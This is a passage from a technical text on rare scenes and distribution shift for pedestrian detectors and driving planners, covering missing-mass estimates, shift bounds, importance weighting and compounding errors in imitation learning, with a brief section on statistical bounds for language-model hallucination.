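If 2,000 types appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000,000 scenes, the estimated share of scenes that belong to unseen types is 0.2%. At that rate, a fleet that meets 100,000 scenes a day would meet about 200 scenes of unseen types daily. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that, for a sample of n scenes, the estimate is off by at most 1/n on average, and shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n. For a million scenes, this means a typical error of no more than 0.08 percentage points. If another 1,000 types appeared exactly twice in the example, the typical error would be far smaller, about 0.006 percentage points.

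The estimate's assumptions matter more than this statistical error. It assumes that scenes are independent, but frames from one video are not. If every rare event lasts ten frames and developers count frames, no rare type appears exactly once, and the estimate is zero. The sample must also come from the same distribution as the scenes in operation, so the estimate does not cover a new city or a new kind of vehicle. It gives only the total probability of the unseen types and does not identify them or show whether they are dangerous. The detector may handle many of them well, since it can recognise a person in a combination of clothing and weather absent from its training data.

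Someone must also decide what counts as a type. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) estimate the total probability of types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. One of their datasets holds 1,533 five-second recordings from body-worn motion sensors. The researchers got 14 types when they sorted the recordings by activity, and 78 when they also distinguished sensor tilt and movement intensity. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples.

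They found the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and take this as evidence that the method is general. The evidence is weak because almost any detailed sorting of 275 admissions leaves most groups with fewer than five members. A pedestrian detector's training data has plenty of examples of the type "person crossing" but may have none of the narrower type "person with a pushchair crossing in low sun behind a bus". Engineers can make the estimate as high or low as they like unless they justify their division of scenes by what changes the detector's behaviour.

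Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each type by the consequences of an error, since its probability reflects only exposure and not severity.

More driving reduces the total probability of unseen hazards more slowly when that probability is spread over many rare hazards. One hazard that occurs in 1 in 10,000 scenes has the same total probability as 10,000 hazards that each occur in 1 in 100 million. A fleet will almost certainly meet the single hazard within 100,000 scenes. After 10 million scenes, it will have met only about a tenth of the 10,000 rarer ones, and fixing those would leave about 90% of the original probability. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises this objection to the approach of ISO 21448, in which engineers find triggering conditions and fix them one by one. Even if the car handles every known hazard, finding enough of the remaining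 ones may cost too much if there are very many and each is rare.

### Facts that appear only once

Good–Turing reasoning also gives a lower limit on certain errors of language models. Kalai and Vempala derived it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. In simplified form, the bound is

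hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small error terms

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a language model that has only been pretrained should give a false date for at least 20% of birthdays.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text estimates the total probability of true facts missing from it. A calibrated model's probabilities match real frequencies over groups of statements to which it assigns similar probabilities. It must therefore give roughly this much probability to statements that are not in the training text. Nothing in the data shows which unseen birthdays are true, and each person has 364 false dates and only one true one, so nearly all of that probability falls on false statements.

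Kalai and colleagues reach the same result with a more general argument. They use the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements, minus both the ratio of valid to false statements and a term for miscalibration. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce false ones.

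The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, which follow no learnable pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts them with systematic facts, whose truth follows from rules, as in arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent references, because article titles usually appear many times in a large body of text. The proof also assumes that the training text is an error-free, independent sample and that true statements are rare among plausible ones. According to *Innovation* (2026), one form of the bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible statements.

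The bound may also not hold if a model is badly calibrated. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" or only repeats its training text makes no false statements. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations persist after further training partly because benchmarks encourage guessing by giving a point for a correct answer and none for admitting uncertainty.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films and varying how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%, half the slope expected of a perfectly calibrated model. Miscalibration also rose. In further experiments, including some with larger language models, they repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make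 the models overconfident about those facts. This cut hallucinations by up to 40%, with a significant reduction in six of eight configurations.

The bound does not carry over to a pedestrian detector, because an unseen pedestrian looks much like those in the training images, whereas an unseen birthday is unrelated to the known ones. The Good–Turing estimate of how often a system will meet something new applies to both cases. Whether the system then fails depends on how well the patterns it has learned apply to the new case.

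### Results on rare driving scenes

The figure of 0.03% comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi operator. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, for training and testing end-to-end planners, models that turn sensor data directly into a path for the car. An automatic search of logs covering 6,391,012 miles flagged 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of the flagged material, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

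The 0.03% is thus the share of driving that met Waymo's criteria for unusual scenes, which include roadworks and debris as well as pedestrians, and not the rate of dangerous events. The search also relies on labels from automatic detection and tracking. A pedestrian whom this software missed is unlikely to trigger the rule for pedestrians, so the search is worst at finding the scenes that a detector most needs in its training data.

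Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 rare scenarios over two years for the KITScenes LongTail dataset, including accidents, road closures, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, they tested seven planners without further training. Average scores ranged from 2.74 to 5.06, where scores between 3 and 5 correspond to ignoring instructions or driving at the wrong speed. The best planner, Alpamayo 2, writes out its reasoning before it acts. Its planned path averaged 2.5 metres from the reference path, compared with 10.9 metres for UniAD, a conventional end-to-end planner.

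Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Three of the four reasoning models did, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, below two of the conventional planners. Scarcity may not be the only cause of the low scores, since the planners also had to handle unfamiliar recordings.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer et al., 2026) reports tests of two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, in a simulator that stages stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of cases and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%, although both had collision rates below 0.1% on recordings of normal driving. The two measures differ, so their ratio means little, but the low rates on normal recordings were no indication of how often the planners would collide in the staged scenarios.

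In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle but failed to respond safely. More training scenes for detection would therefore have prevented few of those collisions. However, the tests included no dangerous encounters with pedestrians or cyclists, so they do not show whether detection would be equally reliable for a half-hidden child.

### Collecting and reweighting rare scenes

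The most direct remedy is to search driving logs for rare scenes. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to rate the difficulty of clips from the logs of Motional, a driverless-car company. Experts confirmed 81.72% of the flagged clips as rare and difficult, and the dataset has 20,000 clips. Planners that were also trained on the dataset's written explanations of each scene planned better, even when they produced no text while driving.

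The 81.72% is the share of flagged clips that were valid, so it doesn't measure how many valid clips the model failed to flag. Huang and colleagues also kept a clip only if something unusual had changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake. This excludes many uninteresting scenes, but it can exclude a clip in which the car failed to detect a pedestrian and passed without braking. Tesla's "shadow mode", which Liu and Feng mention, could find some of these cases because it compares what a human driver does with what the software would have done. Liu and Feng add that the literature gives no details of how it works.

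Developers can also give more weight to the rare scenes they already have. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes a planner that learned only from the examples with the highest losses in each batch. It drove more safely in rare events but worse in common ones. Wrong labels also typically produce high losses, so this method can direct training towards them. Reweighting also cannot help with types of scene that are missing from the data.

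Ordinary scenes can supply some of the missing information about danger. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a library of 16,000 paths for those that, in recorded scenes, stayed within a metre of the human driver's path on average but failed a safety check. They found at least one such path for 85.8% of the training examples and trained a planner to avoid them. The planner scored 93.3 on routine scenes and 40.4 on a set of difficult ones, where it had a relative gain of 4.1% over the best comparable model. That gain is small compared with the gap between routine and difficult scenes. The gap may remain partly because unsafe paths through ordinary streets are not examples of emergencies.

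### Simulated and generated scenes

Developers can stage as many emergencies as they want in a simulator without endangering anyone. *TaCarla*, by Gorgülü, Dağ and colleagues (2026), contains over 2.85 million simulated frames from 36 kinds of scenario. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars in 338 of its scenarios, compared with 20 and 90 in two earlier simulated datasets.

Simulated data is also imbalanced. Gorgülü and colleagues report that the rule-based driver that recorded their data tends towards moderate speeds, that right turns outnumber left turns, and that driving straight ahead is still overrepresented. The dataset has 67,985 labelled pedestrians but more than 7.9 million labelled cars. Zeng and Dong (2026) write in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that purely synthetic simulators differ noticeably from reality. An even more basic limit is that people decide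 which scenarios to simulate. A simulator can supply thousands of versions of a hazard that engineers have thought of, but this does little to address the scenarios that ISO 21448 classes as unknown and unsafe.

Seyam and colleagues instead used an algorithm to search for hazards. They built a fast approximation of each planner, then searched for movements of another vehicle that would make the planner crash. They tried to compute a safe escape from each of these attacks and rejected the 15% that had none. They rendered 50 scenes per planner as realistic video and mixed them with normal driving for further training. The table compares the resulting collision rates with those for other sets of 50 scenes, averaged over three training runs.

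| Scenes used for further training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from a disturbed path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Close passes by vehicles, not aimed at a planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Fifty scenes roughly halved the collision rates, with no change to the design of either planner and little effect on normal driving. This is good evidence that a lack of suitable examples caused many of the collisions. But the scenes helped most when they targeted the planner's own weaknesses, so developers may have to generate new scenes for each model. For DiffusionDrive, the approximation predicted only 54% of the collisions that the real planner had on recorded scenes, which suggests the search also misses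 many of that planner's weaknesses.

The measured benefit of training on close passes also depends on the test. This training gave DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate on Challenger, another synthetic test, in which the car's movements do not affect what happens next. The same training brought no improvement in the simulator that responds to the car's movements.

A lower collision rate in a simulator does not show that the generated scenes cover real hazards. The video generator learned from nuScenes, a set of ordinary driving recordings, so it may reproduce rare sights badly or not at all. The search could vary only the movements of one other vehicle, so it might find a new way to cut in, but not a man with a mattress or a wheelchair user hidden by a hedge. A stronger test would take real near misses that happened after the scenes were generated, count how many resemble a generated scene,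 and check whether the planner now handles them better.

### Too few cases to measure

The remaining risk is hard to measure because a random test sample contains so few critical scenes. At a share of 0.03%, a sample of 100,000 scenes contains about 30 critical ones. If a detector fails in 9 of those 30, its measured failure rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 48%. A remedy that halves the true rate would prevent four or five failures in such a test, a difference that could easily be chance, and would raise overall accuracy by less than 0.005 percentage points. Waymo's eleven scene categories would each contain fewer than three of the 30 scenes on average.

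Differences in detection rate between groups of people are even harder to find. TaCarla has a single label for pedestrians, "walker", so its detection rate averages over adults, children and wheelchair users. Separate labels would help only if the test set contained enough people from each group. If 1 in 2,000 pedestrians used a wheelchair, a test set of 10,000 pedestrians would contain about five wheelchair users. Even if the detector found all five, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would extend down to 57%.

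Developers can get narrower intervals by testing on collections of rare scenes, which costs much less than driving the hundreds of millions of miles that Liu and Feng consider necessary to evaluate a car's safety on ordinary roads. But the mix of scenes in the collection depends on how people selected them. Developers cannot turn a failure rate on the collection into an expected number of people hit unless they also know how often each kind of scene occurs on the road.

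## Shift between training and operating distributions

After developers measure how often each kind of scene occurs, those frequencies can change and new kinds of scene can appear. Both are examples of distribution shift. Research papers usually call the training distribution the source and the operating distribution the target.

### Kinds of shift

Consider a simplified detector that receives a small crop x of the camera image and decides whether it shows a person (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of crop and correct answer, and it can be factored in two ways:

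p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a fleet that used to drive mostly by day starts a night service. The crops become darker on average, but any particular crop is as likely to show a person as before. According to *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026), whether a model needs adapting to covariate shift depends on the modelling regime. If the model class contains the correct function and there is enough data to find it, that function is the best choice under both distributions. With a more limited network, the function that best fits the training data may make errors on rare night crops in order to do better on common day crops, and it becomes a poor choice once night crops are common.

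In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Outside a stadium on match day, more crops contain people, although the people and the background look the same as elsewhere. This changes the best answer for ambiguous crops. Suppose a blurred shape is 50 times as common among crops with a person as among crops without one. The probability that the shape is a person is 34% if 1 in 100 crops shows a person, and 85% if 1 in 10 does. A detector tuned for the 1-in-100 rate would ignore the shape in both cases.

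In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same image crop has a different correct answer. This happens if the developers decide that people on electric scooters no longer count as pedestrians. It can also happen without any such decision, since a dark bundle in a doorway may usually be a rubbish bag in the training city but a sleeping person in another. The kind of shift depends partly on what the input contains. A thermal camera could distinguish the bag from the person, and if its image were added to the input, the same change between cities would count as covariate shift.

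Some inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs that can occur under it. If the developers recorded all their images in summer, a person in falling snow is such an input. The training distribution does not define p(y|x) for such inputs, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that this makes concept shift ill-defined.

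Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. At night, for example, images are darker, there are fewer pedestrians, and some street lamps may produce colours absent from the training data. It is also hard to establish which kind of shift has occurred. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) notes that no statistical test can verify covariate shift. Hardly any camera image occurs twice, for instance, so there are almost no identical inputs whose labels one could compare.

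### Mismatch at release and change over time

A shift can exist from the first day of operation, for example when a company trains its detector on recordings from a dry region and releases it in a rainy one. It can also develop later, as lenses age, fashions change and new vehicles appear.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) classifies shifts in systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards, according to what changes and when. It lists five components that can change: the starting situation, the observations, how the system carries out its chosen actions, how the world responds, and the reward. In a car, a scratched lens changes the observations, worn brakes change how the car carries out an action, and ice changes how the world responds. Any of the five can change between training and release,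 during operation, or both.

Wibowo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms in small grid worlds and found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component changed. None of the studies they reviewed tested a change in observations or in how a system carries out its actions. Although grid worlds are far simpler than streets, the result shows that robustness to one kind of shift does not imply robustness to the others. A claim that a detector is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless it specifies the shifts.

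Developers can find an existing mismatch between training and operating data before release by labelling images from the place where the car will drive. No test before release can rule out a later change, so they have to repeat the measurement once the car is in service.

### A change in the mix alone

The overall miss rate can rise even if the detector works as well as before in every condition. Suppose it misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 8% by night, and let q be the share of pedestrians it meets at night. Then

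miss rate = (1 − q) × 1% + q × 8% = 1% + q × 7 percentage points

| Pedestrians met by day and night | Missed by day, per 10,000 met in total | Missed by night, per 10,000 met in total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 90 | 80 | 1.7% |
| 50% and 50% | 50 | 400 | 4.5% |
| 20% and 80% | 20 | 640 | 6.6% |

The first two rows repeat the 1.7% and 4.5% from the earlier breakdown of errors, where the 2.8-point difference was listed as the change due to shift. All three rows use the same model. The ODD may also be the same, since "urban roads, day and night" describes all of these mixes.

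According to the formula, no mix of day and night can raise the miss rate above 8%, but this limit holds only if conditions at night stay the same. Suppose the 8% night rate is the average of 2% on lit streets and 14% on unlit roads, with equal numbers of pedestrians on each. If the night service moves entirely to unlit roads, the night rate rises to 14%. Unlit roads can be divided further in the same way, by rain or clothing colour.

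### The Ben-David bound

Labelling images from operation is expensive, so developers would like an upper limit on the error in operation that needs labels only from the training distribution. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to functions that sort inputs into two classes, like the crop detector. With R for the error rate under the training distribution and R′ for the error rate in operation, it reads

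R′(f) ≤ R(f) + ½d + λ

The first term, R(f), is the error of the learned function f under the training distribution, which an ordinary test estimates.

The second term contains the divergence d. Any two functions in the model class disagree with each other on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of operating inputs. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs of functions, is ½d. Developers can estimate divergences of this kind without labels by training a classifier to distinguish training images from operating images. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence.

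The third term, λ, is the lowest joint error of any function in the class, where joint error is the sum of a function's error under the training distribution and its error in operation. If λ is large, no function in the class works well under both distributions, and training on one gives little reason to expect success on the other. Concept shift can make λ large even if the images look exactly the same as before.

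The proof takes three steps. Let g be the function that achieves λ.

1. In operation, f is wrong at most as often as g is wrong plus as often as f and g disagree.
2. The two disagree at most ½d more often in operation than on training inputs.
3. On training inputs, they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so at most R(f) + R(g) of the time.

Adding these up gives the bound.

The day and night example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose the crop detector has error rates of 1% by day and 8% by night. A large network class probably contains two functions that agree on every day crop and disagree on every night crop. They disagree on 10% of inputs in the 90/10 training mix and 50% in the 50/50 operating mix, so ½d is 40 percentage points. The bound then limits the error in operation to 41.7% plus λ, while the actual error is 4.5%. If all training images were from the day and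 all operating images from the night, ½d would be 100 points and the bound would allow any error rate. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) illustrates that the bound is vacuous whenever functions in the class can separate the two distributions perfectly.

The bound is loose because d measures the worst case. The bound has to hold for every function in the class, whereas developers need a limit for only one.

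Estimating d from finite samples adds another term, which grows with the VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way). With a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a deep network, and a million unlabelled images from each distribution, this term alone is about 21, or 2,100%. Reducing it to one percentage point would take roughly ten trillion images.

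λ includes the error in operation, so estimating it requires labels that the developers lack. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) confirms that this requirement generally cannot be avoided, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes λ as "widely recognized as loose and non-estimable".

Breitholtz and Johansson searched the literature for a bound on error that could serve as a guarantee for neural networks. They listed 25 bounds, none from a paper that had calculated the whole bound. They then calculated four themselves, on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and all four exceeded 100%. Using part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the analysis brought some below 100%.

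The bound has been more useful as a guide to designing algorithms. Many methods reduce the divergence by training a network to produce internal features that look alike for both distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach as addressing two of the bound's three terms. The third term can grow in the process. For example, a network might make night images resemble day images by mapping people at night to the same features as bushes by day. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple counterexample in which the features match and the training error is small, yet the method fails in operation.

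### Tighter bounds with an extra assumption

Rosenfeld and Garg get a tighter limit by considering only the function the developers want to use. They train a second function, the critic, to agree with the first on training inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on operating inputs. If the critic's answers were correct, the first function's error would be higher on operating inputs than on training inputs by the difference between the two disagreement rates. They add this difference and an allowance for the finite sample to the measured error. The result is a valid limit if the true labels are at least as favourable to the first function as the critic's answers.

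In tests on 11 image datasets, the limit from one version of the method held in 98.9% of cases and was on average 15 percentage points away from the true error. The limit from a more cautious version always held, but the average gap was 28 points. Four earlier methods, which estimate the error instead of bounding it, were off by only 7 to 11 points, but their estimates were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. These figures exclude networks trained to make the two distributions look alike. For those networks, the first version's limit held in only 75% of cases, because such training is designed to remove the differences that the critic relies on.

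A gap of 15 points may be tolerable for an image search tool, but it is far too wide to show that a detector misses no more than 1.7% of pedestrians. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound. The main reason to trust it on a new dataset is therefore its success on past ones.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the loss functions used to train critics can favour one that falls short of the maximum disagreement, even with unlimited data. The calculated limit is then too low. Their corrected loss found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested.

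### Importance weighting

If the developers know how the frequency of inputs has changed, they can correct for it. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training or test example by

w(x) = p′(x) / p(x)

where p′ is the distribution in operation. An input that is five times as common in operation counts five times. Since p(x) × w(x) = p′(x), the weighted average under the training distribution equals the ordinary average in operation, provided that p(y|x) has not changed and that p(x) is positive wherever p′(x) is.

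When the mix of day and night images shifts from 90/10 to 50/50, each day example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each night example a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. With miss rates of 1% by day and 8% by night, the weighted miss rate is 0.9 × 0.56 × 1% + 0.1 × 5 × 8% = 4.5%. The developers obtain the correct figure without labelling new images.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few examples carry much of the weight. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the actual sample size by the average squared weight. By this rule, 10,000 test pedestrians reweighted to a 50/50 split between day and night have an effective sample size of about 3,600. If just 1% of the test pedestrians had been at night, each night example would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 400.

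Weighting fails when operation includes conditions that are missing from the test set. Suppose that 5% of pedestrians in operation appear in snow and that the test set contains no snow. The weighted sum covers only the other 95% and counts no misses in snow, which lowers the estimated miss rate from 4.5% to 0.95 × 4.5% = 4.3%. If the detector actually misses 60% of pedestrians in snow, the true rate is 7.3%.

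According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), operating inputs that the training data do not cover are typical of many modern problems with high-dimensional inputs, such as images. A new camera can be enough to produce them. Developers often estimate importance weights with a classifier that distinguishes training images from operating images. If the new camera adds a slight colour cast that lets the classifier separate the two sets perfectly, the estimated weights are all zero or infinite, even though people in the images look much the same to a human viewer.

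In their experiments, Breitholtz and Johansson found that a bound based on importance weighting was the tightest they could calculate without labels for the operating data. But they tested it under favourable conditions. They created the training and operating data by mixing the same two datasets in different proportions, which guaranteed overlap and meant that no input was more than about 11 times as common in operation as in training. They also assumed that the weights were known exactly. The bound applies to the average error of networks drawn at random around the trained one, whereas a car uses a single network.

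### Impossibility theorems

It would be natural to hope that a better algorithm could overcome these limits by making fuller use of unlabelled images from operation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that no algorithm can do so without further assumptions. They consider a learner that receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from operation, and they examine three assumptions:

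1. The two input distributions are similar, so that d is small.
2. One function in the model class does well under both, so that λ is small.
3. Only covariate shift occurs, so that p(y|x) stays the same.

Assumptions 1 and 2 together are enough for learning to succeed, and the theorems show that assumption 3 cannot replace either of them. For every learning algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a case that satisfies assumptions 1 and 3 in which the algorithm has an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. The same holds for assumptions 2 and 3.

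The construction for assumptions 1 and 3 starts with many closely spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The training distribution uses only the odd points, all with the label 0, and the operating distribution uses only the even points. Any interval contains almost the same share of each distribution, so the two are nearly indistinguishable to simple functions that split the line at a threshold. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both distributions, so no labels can conflict.

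The even points could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and the learner would receive the same data in either case. Whatever function it returns, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

A second pair of examples shows what this means for importance weighting. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 have the label 0, and all others have the label 1. The model class contains only functions that answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The function that fits the training data best has its threshold at 0.7 and is wrong only between 0.9 and 1. In operation, all inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, so weighting selects a function that answers 1 in this range. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if the labels there are still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they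 have changed to 0. The learner has the same data in both cases.

The change of labels in the second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues restore it with the trick of odd and even points. Requiring overlapping supports does not help either. They note that one can give each excluded point a tiny probability without changing the result, because samples of realistic size will almost never contain it.

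Worst-case bounds allow for labels that rarely occur in practice. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that if the true labels were the worst possible, accuracy after a shift would be exactly 0%, which hardly ever happens. People at night still have heads and legs, and a function that recognises them by day will usually recognise many of them at night. The theorems are compatible with this. They rule out a guarantee based on the data alone, so a safety case has to state and justify some assumption about how the two distributions are related.

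Stronger assumptions can make learning possible, but sometimes only with unrealistically large samples. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the required sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of this sample can be unlabelled.

### Shift that the system causes itself

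In a car, the operating distribution also depends on what the detector does. If the detector misses a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the car keeps its speed, and a second later the camera records the same person from much closer. Recordings of human drivers contain few such images because the drivers would have braked, so one error leads to inputs that the training data barely cover. Other people's responses to the car can also shift the distribution. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, they may step into the road more often than they did when the developers collected their data.

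Researchers have studied the effect most thoroughly in imitation learning, where a policy (a function from situations to actions) learns from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the policy's errors can compound.

Suppose the learned policy chooses a wrong action in a share ε of the expert's situations, and that a wrong action costs at most 1. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in situations that the expert would also have reached. The probability of a mistake within T steps is at most εT. After that, the policy may be in unfamiliar situations and do everything wrong for up to T steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

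εT × T = εT²

For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, this is 10. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the figure would be εT = 0.1.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the bound is a worst case, but that some problems reach it. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps can consist of a 10% chance of error at the first step and none afterwards. If the policy never recovers from that error, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the risk is instead 0.001 at every step, again without recovery, the expected number is about 4.9.

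### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developers first train a policy on recordings of the expert. They then let this policy act and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. They add these answers to the dataset, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat. The training data therefore come to include the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce.

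This changes how fast the cost grows. Let ε now be the error rate in the policy's own situations, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most uεT. If a driver can correct any single steering error at a cost of 3, an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps adds at most 0.3. But if one wrong action can cause irreversible harm, such as a collision with a pedestrian, u may be as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T.

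Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. It outperformed earlier methods in the two games. Using the method on a real road means letting a half-trained policy drive. The expert can take over part of the time in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues recommend this for a different reason, which is that the first policies make many mistakes and reach situations that no longer matter once the policy improves.

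### When compounding is milder or worse

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation from recordings can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. They use the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Summed over a recording, this loss measures how probable the expert's whole sequence of actions is under the policy, so a low loss limits deviations over the entire drive, not just at single steps.

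In the older analysis, the number of recordings needed for a given total cost grows with T², where T is the length of the task. Foster and colleagues prove that it grows only with T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the model class contains the expert's policy, and the learner uses one policy for all steps. Doubling the length of the task then doubles the number of recordings needed instead of quadrupling it. If the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task is, the number need not grow at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between the learner and the expert.

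This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which starts from a measured error rate per step and remains the best possible when only that rate is known. Foster and colleagues start instead from a number of recordings and show that training with a suitable loss makes better use of them.

Their conditions are hard to meet in driving. Two people will brake at different moments in the same scene, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when experts act partly at random. A human driver also uses information that the camera does not record, such as the sound of a siren, so there may be no function of the image that reproduces the driver's actions.

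Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make compounding errors much worse. A policy that chooses among a few discrete actions can match the expert exactly most of the time, but a learned steering angle is almost always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, with continuous actions, the error in use can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if every step enlarged a deviation by 10%, one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

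This can happen even if the controlled system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and cannot tell from the recordings which system is the real one. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well must destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random actions, and even no action, eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

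The result has exceptions. Plain imitation avoids the problem if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path to include small deviations and their correction. More complex policies can also avoid it. In the simulation, the error was reduced by action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, and by diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and wider data collection as remedies. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can reliably avoid exponential error growth in systems that are unstable by themselves.

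A drawback of chunking in traffic is that a car committed to its next eight actions cannot react to a child who appears after the second action, unless another component interrupts it.

### The remaining risk

After a distribution shift, a measured failure rate may no longer describe the system in use. Suppose a detector may miss at most 2% of pedestrians, and it misses 1% by day and 8% at night. If 10% of the pedestrians in the test appear at night, the overall miss rate is 1.7% and the detector passes. The rate exceeds the limit once more than one in seven pedestrians appear at night. Longer winter evenings could cause this with no change to the software and no journey outside the ODD, although the test result would still be correct for the old mix.

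Developers can estimate a change in the share of pedestrians who are out after dark from unlabelled data, by counting how many of the detected pedestrians appear at night and correcting for the higher miss rate then. If the miss rate at night rises from 8% to 12%, this count will not reveal the increase. Developers then need labels from operation, including labels for people the detector missed, who do not appear in its records.

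## How much performance falls under shift

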